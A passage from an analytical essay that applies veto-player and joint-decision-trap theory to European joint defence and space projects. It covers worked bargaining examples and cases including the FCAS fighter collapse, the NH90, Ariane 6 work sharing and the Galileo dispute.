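| Just after they build it | 4, 6, 10 | 8 | No change | 4 to 8 |
| All ideals have risen by 3 | 7, 9, 13 | 8 | No change | 8 to 10 |
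| All ideals have risen by 6 | 10, 12, 16 | 8 | 8 to 12 | 8 to 16 |

After a rise of 3, every state wants a larger facility than it did before, and two want one larger than the current size of 8. The cautious state now wants 7, so it still vetoes any expansion. After a rise of 6, even the cautious state wants more than 8, and the group can agree on any expansion up to 12.

Under unanimity, the group can expand the facility only once the cautious state's ideal size passes 8, which takes a rise of more than 4. With two votes out of three, it can expand once the middle state's ideal passes 8, which takes a rise of more than 2. If every state's ideal grows by 1 a year, a majority can start expanding in the third year, but a unanimous group has to wait until the fifth. It may then take a large step to catch up.

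The delay can occur without anyone being stubborn or acting in bad faith. It depends on the first bargain. If the cautious state had made the original offer, the facility's size would be 4, and any rise in demand would have allowed the three to expand it. After a rise of 3, they could have agreed on any size up to 10. Instead, the ambitious state got a larger facility at the start but has to wait longer for the first extension.

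### When stability is welcome

Tsebelis does not regard policy stability as good or bad in itself. Whether people want a policy to be hard to change depends on whether they like it. He thinks the ability to change policy quickly is valuable when a small minority controls the government, as in South Africa under apartheid, and that stability is valuable once a country has established civil rights.

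The cautious state's veto delays an expansion its partners want, but it also prevents them from making the state pay for capacity it does not need. In other projects, a veto might stop partners from weakening a safety standard or using shared equipment for military work. Some governments might never join without such protection. Similarly, economists value stability because people invest more readily when they trust that a government will not change the rules afterwards.

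Tsebelis noted that "default solution" would be a more exact term than "status quo", because the existing policy does not always continue when talks fail. Suppose the facility closes unless all three states renew it, and each state's ideal size has risen by 3. The states would then compare each proposal with having no facility. The cautious state would accept any size up to 14, so the ambitious state could propose its ideal of 13 and get it. An expiry date therefore makes expansion possible much sooner. But it would also let the cautious state cut the facility to 7 if it made the offer, and the states could lose the facility altogether if talks broke down.

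In *Community and Autonomy*, Scharpf (2010) described how agreement on European regulation depended on what would happen without it. A country could keep out imports that failed its own product standards. Exporters would keep running into these barriers without a common standard, so every government had something to gain from agreement, although those with high standards could refuse a weak one. But a country could not keep out goods because of how they were made. Countries with lax production rules had a cost advantage without a common rule, so their governments had a reason to block one. Scharpf therefore expected governments to agree more easily on common product rules than on common production rules.

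### How the assumptions differ from Scharpf's

Scharpf wrote in the same book that his model of the joint-decision trap had anticipated Tsebelis's theory. Both men expect a player who prefers the default to block change if it can, but they make different assumptions about how players negotiate.

In *Institutionen und Vetospieler*, Ganghof and Schulze set out the assumptions of the theory in its pure form. Players have complete information and care only about bringing policy as close as possible to their ideal points. They do not change their minds during the talks, and they accept any improvement, however small.

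Scharpf allowed for more kinds of behaviour, including problem-solving, in which governments may discover an option that nobody had considered at the start. In the facility example, after ideals have risen by 3, the cautious state vetoes any size above 8. Engineers might then suggest a separate extension that only the other two states pay for and use. All three could agree to this, but a line that shows only size can't represent it. An analyst could add a second dimension for who pays, but would have to think of it before predicting the result.

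Tsebelis and Scharpf also treat compensation differently. Tsebelis excludes cases in which a player accepts a worse policy in return for a promise on another issue. He does not deny that governments make such deals, but he argues that including them would make almost any outcome acceptable and leave nothing to predict. Scharpf includes side payments in his account, despite his doubts about them.

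Tsebelis's assumptions produce definite predictions, but they may predict deadlock where governments would in fact reach a deal. Scharpf's account allows for such a deal but cannot be used to predict whether governments will reach it. Scharpf noted that cooperation may depend on beliefs and norms that rational-choice models usually leave out.

Side payments are common in pooled technology projects, so Tsebelis's ranges are most reliable as predictions of what governments would accept on the merits of the policy alone. If governments agree on something outside the predicted range, an analyst has good reason to look for a side payment or a new option.

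The two theories agree more closely on why members keep unanimity. Before the three states build their facility, the cautious state can foresee that its partners could build one of size 10 if a decision needed only two of the three votes. It would rather have no facility than one that large, so it has reason to insist on a veto. This fits Scharpf's observation that governments guard their control over future decisions.

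### Can an analyst know the players and their preferences?

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, Steffen Ganghof (2003) argued that the theory is harder to apply than its clear geometry suggests. Researchers have to identify the veto players, find out what each one wants and decide whether different kinds of veto player behave alike. They can rarely observe preferences directly, so they infer them from behaviour. The argument becomes circular if they infer them from the decision they are trying to explain. For example, they might say that a government blocked a plan because it disliked it, when their evidence for the dislike is that the government blocked the plan.

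Researchers can also choose the players to suit the result. Ganghof's example is Giuliano Bonoli's study of pension reform in Britain, where a powerful government made concessions to its opponents. Bonoli kept the veto-player explanation by treating parts of the executive as separate players. Ganghof thought ministers might simply have learned more about the economic or electoral drawbacks of their plan.

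The same danger arises with companies in a joint project. It was easy to call Dassault a veto player after the Franco-German fighter failed. To show that Dassault had a de facto veto, an analyst would need evidence from before the collapse, for example that the governments had no other firm able to lead the design.

Ganghof also distinguishes players' goals from the policies they support to achieve them. German political parties and constitutional judges both accept that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. Parties must also consider budgets, voters and economic efficiency, so they nearly always support unequal rules. Judges, who must consider which rules they can defend in law, may insist on equality.

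This weakens Tsebelis's argument that a court adds little when the parties choose its judges. He expects the court's veto to be absorbed by theirs, because they will pick people who share their views. But judges who share the parties' aims may still want a different policy. Similarly, two governments in a joint project may both want reliable satellite images but prefer incompatible satellites.

Beliefs about policies can change as well. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand also made large cuts, although they did not generally favour lower taxes for the rich. Tsebelis attributed this to the ability of single-party governments to adapt quickly. Ganghof replied that this did not explain why they wanted to cut taxes. He thought that finance ministers had changed their minds about what high rates would achieve. If so, rival parties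 within one country may have changed their minds too, and an extra veto player, such as the Australian Senate, which could have vetoed the cuts, would have mattered little.

Some players also reject small improvements. An opposition party may reject a bill that it mildly prefers to the existing law because the government would get the credit. Ganghof and Thomas Bräuninger represent this with a sacrifice ratio, which compares the greatest distance from its ideal policy that a player will accept with the status quo's distance from that ideal. Tsebelis in effect assumes a ratio of 1.

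Suppose the cautious state in the facility example has a ratio of 0.5, perhaps because its ministers would look weak if they gave too much away. The status quo of 0 is 4 units from its ideal, so it will accept only a facility within 2 units of its ideal, between 2 and 6. The ambitious state can then get at most 6, where it could previously get almost 8. The ratio can also exceed 1, since a small coalition party that wants to stay in office may accept a policy slightly worse than the existing one.

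This extension makes the model more realistic, but researchers must also estimate another number, the ratio. If they choose it after seeing the result, they can make the model fit almost any outcome.

Tsebelis's counting rules partly guard against arbitrary choices because they commit researchers to the same procedure in every country. When researchers cannot locate the status quo, he suggests predicting the average outcome across many possible ones. His claim that an extra veto player never widens the range of possible agreements is also safer than an exact forecast because it does not depend on precise measurements, but it still depends on the other assumptions. For example, a new partner that brings money for side payments could make possible a deal that the original members could not afford.

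Ganghof accepted that veto-player theory had improved the study of political institutions, but thought it might serve better as a framework than as a directly testable theory. If a prediction failed, researchers could always blame poor measurements of what the players wanted. He asked researchers to justify their choice of players and preferences, and to spend less effort on showing that players with a veto use it.

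Treaties for pooled projects usually name the members whose consent a decision requires, and governments often publish technical requirements and spending plans before they negotiate. But governments may exaggerate their demands to win concessions, so an analyst should check public positions against other evidence. For the shared facility, an analyst could estimate each state's needs from its researchers' past requests for time on similar equipment, and write down the predicted range before the governments vote.

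## Does the trap hold when governments, or their companies, can walk away?

Governments can leave most pooled technology projects, and companies can refuse to sign the next contract. The joint-decision trap holds only if members stay in an arrangement that serves them badly because leaving would be worse. Whether the trap can explain the fate of a joint aircraft therefore depends on how hard the project is to abandon.

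### Where Scharpf drew the line

At the end of his 1988 article, Scharpf considered which other groups might fall into the trap. He ruled out groups that meet to make a single decision, and continuing associations that members can leave very easily because membership is worth little to them or they could get the same benefits elsewhere. He also excluded groups whose members have complementary interests and give up little for what they gain, since their private and common interests do not clash. He thought business consortia might belong in this last category.

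Scharpf was less sure about cartels and long-term dealings between suppliers and customers. The participants share some interests and compete over others, but nobody expects them to pursue more than their own advantage. An outsider may see gains that they are missing, but Scharpf did not consider them trapped, because they are where they want to be.

Yet his list of possible cases includes joint ventures, military alliances and legalised communes of squatters in West Berlin, who had put so much into rebuilding their houses that they could not easily move out. A joint fighter aircraft project resembles a consortium, a joint venture and an alliance, so its label does not determine whether the trap applies.

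Scharpf's reasons are more useful than his labels because they suggest what to look for in any project. A project is a good candidate for the trap if members would lose a lot by leaving, the old arrangement continues when they fail to agree, and bargaining keeps them from serving a common interest that they all recognise but that might require sacrifices from them.

### How a voluntary project becomes hard to leave

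Money a government has already spent on a joint project favors staying only because it reduces what the government still has to pay to finish. The spending is not a reason in itself, since the government cannot get the money back whether it stays or leaves.

Suppose a government could develop a fighter alone for €30 billion or pay €20 billion as its share of a joint one. The joint aircraft would be worth €5 billion less to it because it suits its needs less well, so joining leaves the government €5 billion better off. If its partners then insist on changes that reduce the aircraft's value to it by another €6 billion, it will leave.

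Some years later, the government has paid €12 billion of its share. Staying now costs the remaining €8 billion plus the €5 billion disadvantage, or €13 billion. If it leaves, it can reuse joint work worth €4 billion but must pay a cancellation penalty of €2 billion, so its own aircraft would cost €28 billion. Its partners can now impose changes that cost it up to €15 billion before leaving becomes the cheaper option.

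That margin grows if the country loses the skills to build an aircraft alone. The Spanish manufacturer CASA, for example, gradually lost some of its ability to integrate complete systems while Spain was heavily involved in collaborative projects. An imported aircraft may then be the government's only alternative to the joint one.

The contract can also keep the cost of leaving low. If the government in the example could reuse €10 billion of the joint work and owed no penalty, its own aircraft would cost €20 billion and the margin would be only €7 billion. Partners therefore have a strong reason to fight over the rights to use jointly developed technology, since those rights make it easier to leave.

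Where members can leave easily, a serious dispute should break up the project, most likely when they have to sign a new contract. Where leaving has become hard, the project should survive the dispute but may arrive late, cost too much or suit some of its users badly. Collapse is sometimes no worse than survival. A member that can leave is hard to exploit, and its partners, knowing this, may moderate their demands. But easy exit makes members reluctant to share knowledge that a former partner could use to compete with them.

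### What France, Germany and Spain set out to build

President Macron of France and Chancellor Merkel of Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in July 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. Its fighter was to replace French Rafales and German and Spanish Eurofighters from about 2040. *Future Combat Air System* (2021), a paper from the Berlin research institute SWP, compares the design to a set of circles, with the fighter at the centre, accompanied by drones called remote carriers. A protected data network, the combat cloud, would link them to each other and to existing aircraft, ships and satellites.

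The partners divided development into seven fields and gave each a lead company. Dassault led the fighter, Airbus the remote carriers and the combat cloud, and the Spanish company Indra the sensors.

The governments at first committed only €65 million for a concept study and €155 million for the first phase of work on a demonstrator, an experimental aircraft meant to prove the technology. In July 2020 a group of French senators warned in *Le système de combat aérien du futur* that these sums were too small to prevent the partners from turning back. The senators wanted to make the programme irreversible by mid-2021. According to the report's Spanish edition, they proposed a single framework contract lasting until 2025 or 2026 instead of a series of contracts that each needed political approval.

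With separate contracts, the project stopped at the end of each phase unless everyone agreed to continue. The proposed framework contract would have made continuing the default. This would have kept the project going through several years of disagreement, but it would also have held an unhappy partner in for longer.

The governments continued in phases, signing the next contract, worth €3.2 billion, at the end of 2022. Dassault and Airbus agreed on a division of work only under political pressure, according to Archambault (2025) in *How FCAS Can Move Forward*, a memo for the German Council on Foreign Relations. The two research phases together came to about €3.4 billion, roughly 3 per cent of the whole system's expected cost of €100 billion. Building and flying the demonstrator required another agreement.

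### The dispute over leadership and know-how

When France and Germany were the only members, Dassault led work on the fighter with Airbus as its partner. After Spain joined, Airbus represented two of the three countries in that part of the programme, and Dassault complained that it was supposed to lead while its partner could outvote it. Unresolved disagreements went to the three national procurement agencies, according to The French Dispatch's *The Death of FCAS*, a newsletter article that takes France's side. Two of those agencies were Airbus's customers and one was Dassault's.

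The companies also disagreed about what leadership meant. SWP had described a "best athlete" principle, under which each company led the work it had already shown it could do. By 2025 Dassault was demanding this model for the fighter because it thought equal work shares had deprived it of real control. It wanted to choose suppliers and set specifications. Airbus and German industry did not want to become subcontractors on an aircraft their governments were helping to pay for.

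Intellectual property made this harder. SWP warned in 2021 that the partners had to settle who could see and use technical documents before going further. Without access, Germany might depend on the French manufacturer for repairs or be unable to add its own weapons. The French Dispatch reports that Germany and Airbus asked for the final say over the flight controls, cockpit and stealth features, and for the right to use jointly developed technology in later national programmes. The head of Airbus's defence division, Michael Schoellhorn, accused Dassault of wanting "black boxes" that its partners could not open.

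Éric Trappier, Dassault's chief executive, asked how his company would be protected from competition if it shared its existing knowledge and the programme ended two years later. Dassault and Airbus already sold rival fighters. Each had reason to withhold knowledge as long as the other might leave, and withholding it made the project less worth staying in. Doubt about whether the partnership would last also made it hard to build the trust that problem-solving needs.

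The dispute escalated as the demonstrator contract approached. France's armed forces ministry said in an answer published by the Assemblée nationale that both companies had asked for clearer responsibilities in consultations that began in early 2025. In July Macron and Merz told their defence ministers to propose a solution by the end of August. In September Trappier said he would not accept "three people round a table" settling every technical question, according to Hindustan Times' *A European fighter-jet partnership is verging on a break-up*.

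The politicians then began to threaten each other. In October 2025 the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, openly raised the possibility of ending the project, according to *FCAS'ın Çöküşü ve Projede Yer Alan Ülkelerin Alternatif Seçenekleri* (2026), an analysis of the collapse and each country's alternatives by the Turkish think tank SETA. His French counterpart said Germany could not build a fighter. Barone's *SCAF's question mark* (2026) reports that at Dassault's annual press conference in March 2026, Trappier rejected what he saw as an attempt to copy the Eurofighter's shared management.

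### What ended and what continued

Merz and Macron gave up the fighter at a summit in Montenegro in early June 2026. Rinke reported that the two sides looked for a way to keep the FCAS name for the remaining systems, so that Macron could give up the aircraft without declaring the whole project over. In July Macron confirmed that joint work on the aircraft and its engine had stopped and that work on the combat cloud and other parts would continue.

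This partial survival fits the exit test fairly well. The cloud is meant to link many kinds of aircraft, so France and Germany can use it with different fighters. Germany especially wanted it to connect its Eurofighters and American F-35s. Both countries would also lose by building separate networks, since their aircraft might then be unable to exchange data in a joint operation. But Trappier showed little enthusiasm for what was left, telling French senators that "a cloud is a cloud, and a cloud is water vapour", according to Großwald's *Dassault's Trappier Floats a Super-Rafale Fallback and Confirms an Airbus Eurodrone Rupture* (2026).

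The break also damaged a second project, which an estimate of exit costs limited to the fighter would have missed. Dassault and Airbus were partners in the Eurodrone, a large European surveillance drone, and Trappier told the same hearing that Airbus had ordered his company out. According to Airforce Technology (2026), Dassault was reportedly seeking compensation.

### How cheap was it to leave?

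France could leave because it had another way to get a fighter. Dassault had the technical ability to lead a fighter project, and together with the engine maker Safran and the electronics company Thales it could supply the main parts. General Jérôme Bellanger, the head of the French air force, told a parliamentary committee that France would develop a new aircraft under a national programme. He said the FCAS work on stealth, drones and communications would not be lost, according to UA.News' *France to develop Rafale successor independently after FCAS closure*. France's position is therefore close to the version of the invented example in which a departing member can reuse most of what it has paid for.

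Money was a greater obstacle than skill. Trappier estimated that development would cost less than €50 billion, though he has an interest in making a French aircraft look affordable. He had told the senators in July that Dassault could not finance a completely new fighter alone, and suggested an improved Rafale as a fallback. France has made it feasible to leave, but leaving may still be expensive.

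Staying had become less attractive too. Table.Media's *FCAS* (2025) reported that Trappier expected the joint system to be ready around 2045, not 2040. Al Jazeera's *داسو ضد إيرباص.. لماذا فشلت طائرة أوروبا الخارقة؟* (2026), an Arabic article on why the fighter failed, gives later estimates of €170 billion for the cost and 2055 for the date. Bellanger wants the Rafale's successor to begin conventional missions in 2040 and to carry France's next nuclear missile in 2050. If the 2055 estimate was roughly right, the joint aircraft would have missed the 2050 nuclear date, which mattered most to France.

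Germany had fewer skills to fall back on but also needed the aircraft less. Chancellor Merz publicly questioned whether the German air force would need a new piloted fighter at all. Scharpf's two reasons for easy exit thus applied to different partners, since France could find a substitute and Merz doubted how much the benefit was worth. Germany's defence budget was also growing fast, which made other options affordable.

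Germany had begun preparing alternatives before the break. German officials were planning a national project for a combat cloud and a family of drones, and described it as the successor to FCAS, according to Defense Archives' *Germany moves to reframe FCAS with National Plans*. Within days of the announcement in June, Airbus and seven other companies formed an alliance called Team Gen 6 to build a fighter, according to Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*. Such preparations made leaving easier. The French Dispatch takes them as evidence that Germany planned the break while blaming France, but they could equally have been a precaution against a failure that both sides could see coming.

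Even so, Germany's alternatives are less secure than France's. Pistorius has ruled out a German-led fighter because the companies say they cannot manage it alone, according to Presse Augsburg's *Pistorius will Kampfjet-Entscheidung bis Ende März 2027* (2026). Germany could support an Airbus project with other European partners or join the British, Italian and Japanese fighter, known as GCAP. Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, called joining GCAP "possible" in Antena 3's *După eșecul proiectului franco-german, Airbus ar putea intra în consorțiul Marii Britanii*. But GCAP's members must agree unanimously to admit a newcomer, so Germany would again face partners with vetoes. Germany is still checking whether its entry would delay them too much, and plans to decide by the end of March 2027.

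Leaving was also politically difficult. In 2020 the French defence minister, Florence Parly, had called FCAS "above all a political project", as a French deputy recalled in a parliamentary question (Maurel, in *Impasse du programme d'avion de combat du futur SCAF*). Politicians who had presented the aircraft as proof of European unity could not easily cancel it. Hindustan Times reported that by February 2026 the project survived mainly because neither leader knew how to end it without losing face. For several months, then, FCAS did resemble a trap, because leaders continued a project they had lost confidence in. Embarrassment delayed the exit, but little money or equipment stood in the way once they had agreed on how to word it.

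The collapse is one case, and once a partner has left, it is easy to say that it had little to lose by leaving. The French senators' warning is valuable because it came six years earlier and gave the right reason. SWP, in a paper subtitled "Too Big to Fail", also saw a risk of collapse and expected failure to make future joint European projects increasingly unlikely. So far the damage looks smaller than that. Pistorius has said that Germany and France can still develop weapons together if they organise the work differently, and the two countries are cooperating closely on early warning of ballistic missiles.

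### How many players could block the fighter?

Tsebelis's method starts with the three governments, each of which had to agree to the demonstrator contract. The Bundestag's budget committee added a formal approval step in Germany. Spain's interests appear to have matched Germany's for most of the dispute, so its veto probably changed little. The companies are harder to count because no treaty gave them a veto.

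| Player | How it could block | Did it add a separate veto? |
|---|---|---|
| French government | Refuse to sign or pay | Yes |
| German government | Refuse to sign or pay | Yes |
| Bundestag budget committee | Withhold the German money | Only if it disagreed with the government |
| Spanish government | Refuse to sign or pay | Probably absorbed by Germany's |
| Dassault | Refuse to design the aircraft or share knowledge | Yes, on leadership and shared control |
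| Airbus | Refuse a subordinate role | Probably, although it was often close to Berlin |

Some evidence from before the collapse supports counting Dassault as a de facto veto player. The original division of work gave the company the lead on the fighter because of its experience, and France had no second manufacturer ready to take over. A report of the Assemblée nationale also treated clear recognition of Dassault as leader as a condition for building the aircraft.

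Other evidence suggests that the companies' veto is not absolute. Political leaders pushed both companies into a deal in 2022. Trappier told French deputies in April 2025 that Dassault would cooperate if the government ordered it to. That summer the French defence minister, Sébastien Lecornu, insisted that states were in charge and the companies were their contractors. But the 2022 deal covered research, and a government can more easily order a company to sign a contract than make its engineers share what they know with a competitor.

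French and British decisions about earlier combat aircraft help explain how a contractor can block its own government. In France, senior officials and the managers of large defence companies have close ties. According to SWP, the state's armaments agency, the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), trains military engineers partly through placements in industry. A minister who wants to overrule a manufacturer therefore has to rely on technical advice from people who may share the manufacturer's view.

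In 1985, France left the project that became the Eurofighter. Émile Blanc, a senior DGA official, asked the defence minister for permission to withdraw, and the minister trusted his judgement. Blanc had attended the same two engineering schools as Serge Dassault and later ran Snecma, the state-owned engine maker. British ministers had weaker ties of this kind and could impose joint projects on aircraft companies even when those companies lobbied for promising designs of their own.

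Exports also strengthened Dassault's position. It exported about 60 per cent of the combat aircraft it built between 1960 and 1995, so it depended less than many competitors on orders from European partners. However, close ties between a company and the state do not prove that the company got its way against the government's wishes. French ministers and officials may have wanted an independent aircraft industry as much as Dassault did.

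The FCAS dispute also shows why majority voting may not remove the veto of an indispensable player that can leave. Dassault feared that the two national branches of Airbus would outvote it. The branches could have approved a design Dassault opposed, but they would still have needed Dassault to carry it out, so they might have had to act as if the decision required unanimity.

### Did incompatible needs end the aircraft?

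Pistorius told French and German parliamentarians in November 2026 that the companies, not the governments, were responsible for the collapse of FCAS. According to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes*, he thought the founders had paid too much attention to an "ideological superstructure" and too little to organisation and contracts. Blaming the companies is convenient for a minister whose government took part in the decision. It is also an odd defence, because the governments chose the organisation and signed the contracts.

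A rival explanation is that the partners wanted two different aircraft, and that their vetoes merely revealed this. France wanted an aircraft that could land on a carrier and deliver its nuclear weapons. Merz said that Germany needed neither ability. Airbus preferred a heavier fighter than Dassault did. European Interest's *The FCAS failure and the case for a European Defence Union* argues that the companies' quarrel reflected these deeper differences, and that France sought independent control of its forces while Germany was more concerned with working alongside allies. If so, majority voting would not have helped, because the losing country would have had little use for the aircraft.

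This reading has some historical support. President François Mitterrand also blamed different military needs when France left the earlier European fighter project in 1985. France's partners had by then conceded leadership by accepting Dassault as prime contractor, but France still left. However, Mitterrand had reason to cite military needs because doing so was more polite than citing industrial ambition.

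The main problem with this reading is timing. SWP described the carrier and nuclear requirements in January 2021, and the governments still signed a €3.2 billion contract almost two years later. They could also have considered two versions, with the heavier landing gear and other carrier equipment only on the French aircraft. This would have reduced the savings from cooperation. It also would not have settled who led the common design or who owned the knowledge behind it, which the companies had been fighting over since at least 2021.

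Whether partners' needs are compatible also depends on what each could get elsewhere. The states in the earlier example of a shared research facility could agree on any size up to 8 because their only alternative was no facility. Suppose the cautious state, whose ideal size is 4, can now rent capacity that it values as much as a shared facility of size 2. It will accept only sizes between 2 and 6. If the ambitious state can build its own facility, which it values as much as a shared one of size 7, it will accept nothing below 7. No size is then acceptable to both, even though their ideal sizes haven't changed.

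Something similar probably happened to the fighter. France and Germany had wanted different aircraft from the start, but they could accept a compromise while a joint fighter looked much better than the alternatives. As the project fell further behind schedule and grew more expensive, and as each government found other options, the compromise became less attractive to both. The dispute over leadership mattered partly because the leader would decide whose requirements took priority.

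Germany's next choice may help distinguish between the explanations. GCAP already has three founding members and a design under way, so Germany would have limited influence if it joined. If Germany accepts that after refusing a similar position under Dassault, the type of aircraft or distrust of Dassault will look more important than who leads the project. The comparison will be imperfect, because Germany is negotiating from a weaker position than in 2017.

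## What does unanimity do to a project's design, timetable and cost?

France and Germany could not agree on a joint fighter, and both could do without one. Partners that stay together have to agree, and needing everyone's consent affects what they build, when it arrives and how much they pay.

### Minimal designs and overloaded designs

When a design needs unanimous consent, some critics complain that governments strip it down until nobody objects, and others that governments add everyone's demands until it is too heavy, complicated or expensive. Both can happen, even among governments with the same preferences.

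Suppose three states plan to build a helicopter together and split every bill equally. The basic model is worth 100 more to each state than it costs that state. Each also wants one special feature, which is worth 60 to it and nothing to its partners. A feature costs 90 to develop, which is 30 more than it is worth to the group.

If the states vote on one feature at a time, each feature's sponsor votes for it, because the sponsor would pay 30 for something worth 60. The other two states would each pay 30 and gain nothing, so they vote against it. All three features fail, and the states build the basic model.

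Now suppose their military staffs compile a joint list of requirements, and each state refuses to sign unless its own feature is included, so all three go in. Each state gains 60 from its own feature and pays 90 towards the three, so the helicopter is worth only 70 to it. It still signs, because 70 is better than no helicopter. No state wants to give up its feature alone, since it would lose 60 and save only 30. All three states would gain if they dropped their features together. But a state that admits it can do without its feature weakens its position if the others keep theirs, so none wants to be the first to offer.

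A veto therefore tends to produce a minimal design when a feature stays out until everyone accepts it, and an overloaded design when a feature stays in until its sponsor gives it up. How the states divide the bill also matters, because a state that paid for its own feature would not spend 90 on something worth 60. Shared financing led to the same kind of waste in the German hospitals Scharpf described.

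The minimal design is better in this example, but that isn't always true. If a feature were worth 120 to its sponsor, the group would gain by building it, but the other two states would still vote against paying for it.

An aircraft has only one wingspan, so governments that want different sizes have to compromise. They can avoid arguing over radios, sensors and weapons by ordering their own versions. This makes sense if their needs really differ, but they lose some of the savings from a long production run. In aerospace, the price of each unit commonly falls by 15 to 20 per cent whenever production doubles, according to Moravcsik, in *The European armaments industry at the crossroads*. At that rate, if four states ordered 100 aircraft each in four completely different versions, each aircraft would cost about 38 to 56 per cent more than in a single run of 400. If only a quarter of the price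 went on parts that differ, the increase would be about 10 to 14 per cent.

Separate versions also make equipment more expensive to maintain. Heuninckx reports that maintenance and other support make up half or more of a weapon's lifetime cost, and that partners could save up to 15 per cent of their support costs by sharing that support. They lose most of that saving if each country modifies its version independently.

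### What the NH90 and the A400M show

France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands set out to develop the NH90 military helicopter together. It has two main versions, one for carrying troops and one for use from ships. According to Defense Industry Daily's *NH90*, national changes have produced many sub-variants, which have affected production and modernisation. At least six countries chose the same equipment to warn of missiles and launch decoys, but Sweden fitted a Saab system and Norway an American one. An unofficial count in doc.surf's *NHIndustries NH90*, a copy of an encyclopaedia article, gives 24 variants among the 515 helicopters delivered by March 2024, an average of about 21 per variant.

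Around the time of its 200th delivery, the manufacturer, NHIndustries, was planning to reduce variety by offering new customers a single standard based on a model for Qatar, according to Shephard Media's *NHI looks to standardise NH90 programme*. Some users have complained that too few of their helicopters are fit to fly, as Jennings reported in *Airbus 'convinced proper structures in place' to improve NH90 user experience*. Many versions make it harder to stock spare parts, though a helicopter can be unreliable for other reasons.

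The NH90 helicopter has multiple versions, but it is weak evidence about the effects of unanimity. Sweden and Norway were customers, not founding partners, so they had no veto over the original design. They still got their own equipment, because a manufacturer that wants a sale has reason to accept special requests.

Cost overruns are also weak evidence of unanimity's effects. In February 2010 France's audit court, the Cour des comptes, criticised large overruns on the multinational NH90 and Tiger helicopters and A400M transport aircraft, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 72205*. But it also criticised overruns on the Rafale, which France developed alone.

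The partners in the A400M seem to have started with more agreement about what they needed. CSIS's *Solving Europe's Defense Dilemma* cites the A400M and the Eurofighter as large joint projects that arose when several countries prioritised the same requirements at the same time. But Keohane (2002), in *The EU and armaments co-operation*, found that the A400M was still only a plywood model five years after nine countries had agreed they needed a new transport aircraft. He blamed delays over budgets and a lack of political commitment. The A400M's early history is therefore better evidence of funding problems than of overloaded or minimal designs.

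### How to pay a member that loses

A side payment can win over a member that would lose from a change, but the form of the payment affects how much the group gains. Suppose an upgrade to shared equipment would leave one state better off by 50, another better off by 30, and a third worse off by 20. The group would gain 60, but the third state will refuse unless it receives at least 20. It can demand up to 80, the other two states' combined gain.

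If the two winners pay in cash, the amount affects only how the three states divide the gain of 60. But governments often pay in contracts instead. Suppose the third state demands contracts worth 40 to it, and its firms are so much less efficient that these contracts cost the winners 70.

| Arrangement | Two winners together | Third state | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade without compensation | +80 | −20 | +60, but the third state vetoes it |
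| Cash payment of 40 | +40 | +20 | +60 |
| Work worth 40 that costs 70 | +10 | +20 | +30 |

The inefficient work share wastes 30 and halves the joint gain. It also leaves less room for agreement, since the winners can now offer the third state at most 50. If the waste exceeded 60, no offer of work could get the upgrade approved.

Governments have reason to accept some waste, because a minister can show voters a new factory but would find it hard to explain a large payment to a foreign treasury. Heuninckx cites estimates that fair-return rules can add 33 to 100 per cent to a programme's potential cost, but points out that some of this money builds up industry in the countries that receive the work. The cost also depends on how strictly governments apply the rule. If work and payment must balance separately in development and production, a country cannot accept less development work in return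 for more production work, or the reverse.

In 2016, European governments knowingly accepted an inefficient division of work on the Ariane 6 rocket. The Italian company Avio was due to make all the casings for the rocket's strap-on boosters, which also serve as the first stage of the smaller Vega-C. Germany wanted work for its own company, MT Aerospace, and the two countries agreed to split production. The German side argued that its new technology would make the casings 30 per cent cheaper, enough to pay for a second production line.

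Avio's chief executive, Giulio Ranzo, conceded in an interview with SpaceNews that dividing production of Ariane 6 was inefficient. He said he would make everything in one place if the rocket were his. But there would not have been enough money to develop it without several countries taking part, and accepting the inefficiency was part of what secured Germany's contribution.

A country whose money the others need can demand a share of the work even under a majority rule. The European Space Agency's launcher director told SpaceNews that the 2016 decision on Ariane 6 required a double two-thirds majority rather than unanimity, and that the casings had still caused a long discussion.

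### The Berlin meeting on Galileo and Ariane 6

The Italians disliked the split, and governments reopened it two years later. The council of the European Space Agency (ESA) met in Berlin on 26 April 2018, the same day as ESA's *Panel on Ariane 6 at the Berlin Air and Space Show* (2018). According to de Selding's *ESA Galileo decision blocked by Britain*, the council faced two disputes, one over the work on Ariane 6 and the other over Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system.

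Governments made progress on the rocket by exchanging work. They agreed that Italy would make Germany's share of the casings and give up work on a turbopump, which feeds propellant to an engine. They settled the details at ESA's launcher board meeting in Frascati on 17 and 18 May. SpaceNews reported that the German division of ArianeGroup, the main contractor, would make the turbopumps. Germany would also redirect about €70 million from the second production line to research on a lighter carbon-fibre upper stage, which could let the rocket carry another 1,000 kilograms, but not before 2025.

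The exchange removed a duplicate production line, so in this case a side payment reduced waste. On 14 June the participating states agreed to fund the completion of Ariane 6 (ESA, 2018).

The agreement to move the turbopump work proved hard to carry out. By November 2025 the plan was to move it from Italy to France, but it was still unclear when it would leave Italy, according to European Spaceflight's *ArianeGroup–Avio Deal Outlines Extended Transition of Turbopump Manufacturing to France* (2025). The move was meant to compensate the French site at Vernon for upper-stage work it had lost to Germany under a 2019 deal, so governments were using one side payment to make up for another.

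The Galileo dispute was harder to settle. ESA buys Galileo satellites on behalf of the EU but is a separate organisation, so Britain would remain a member after leaving the EU. As Britain prepared to leave, the European Commission intended to exclude British firms from work on the system's encrypted signal, which governments and armed forces use. Britain threatened to veto a measure to advance work on Galileo, and the council withdrew it.

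Britain wanted full access to Galileo's secure signal and the right for its firms to keep competing for contracts. The Centre for European Reform's *A hitchhiker's guide to Galileo and Brexit* (2018) cited industry representatives as saying that Britain had paid about 12 per cent of Galileo's annual budget and won about 15 per cent of the contracts by value. The next tenders, for €400 million of work on new satellites, required firms to guarantee that they would do the work on EU territory. Bloomberg's *U.K. Said to Threaten Veto on EU's New Galileo Contract Tenders* (2018) reported that the decision had to be unanimous and that Britain wanted to delay it while negotiating a compromise.

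The other members of ESA could not win Britain's consent by offering something in return, as Germany and Italy had done with each other. They could offer work on rockets, but only the EU could grant access to the secure signal. Rebecca Evernden of the UK Space Agency told a House of Lords inquiry, the Select Committee on the European Union's *Brexit* (2018), that ESA had to manage the contracts on the EU's terms and had no power to change them.

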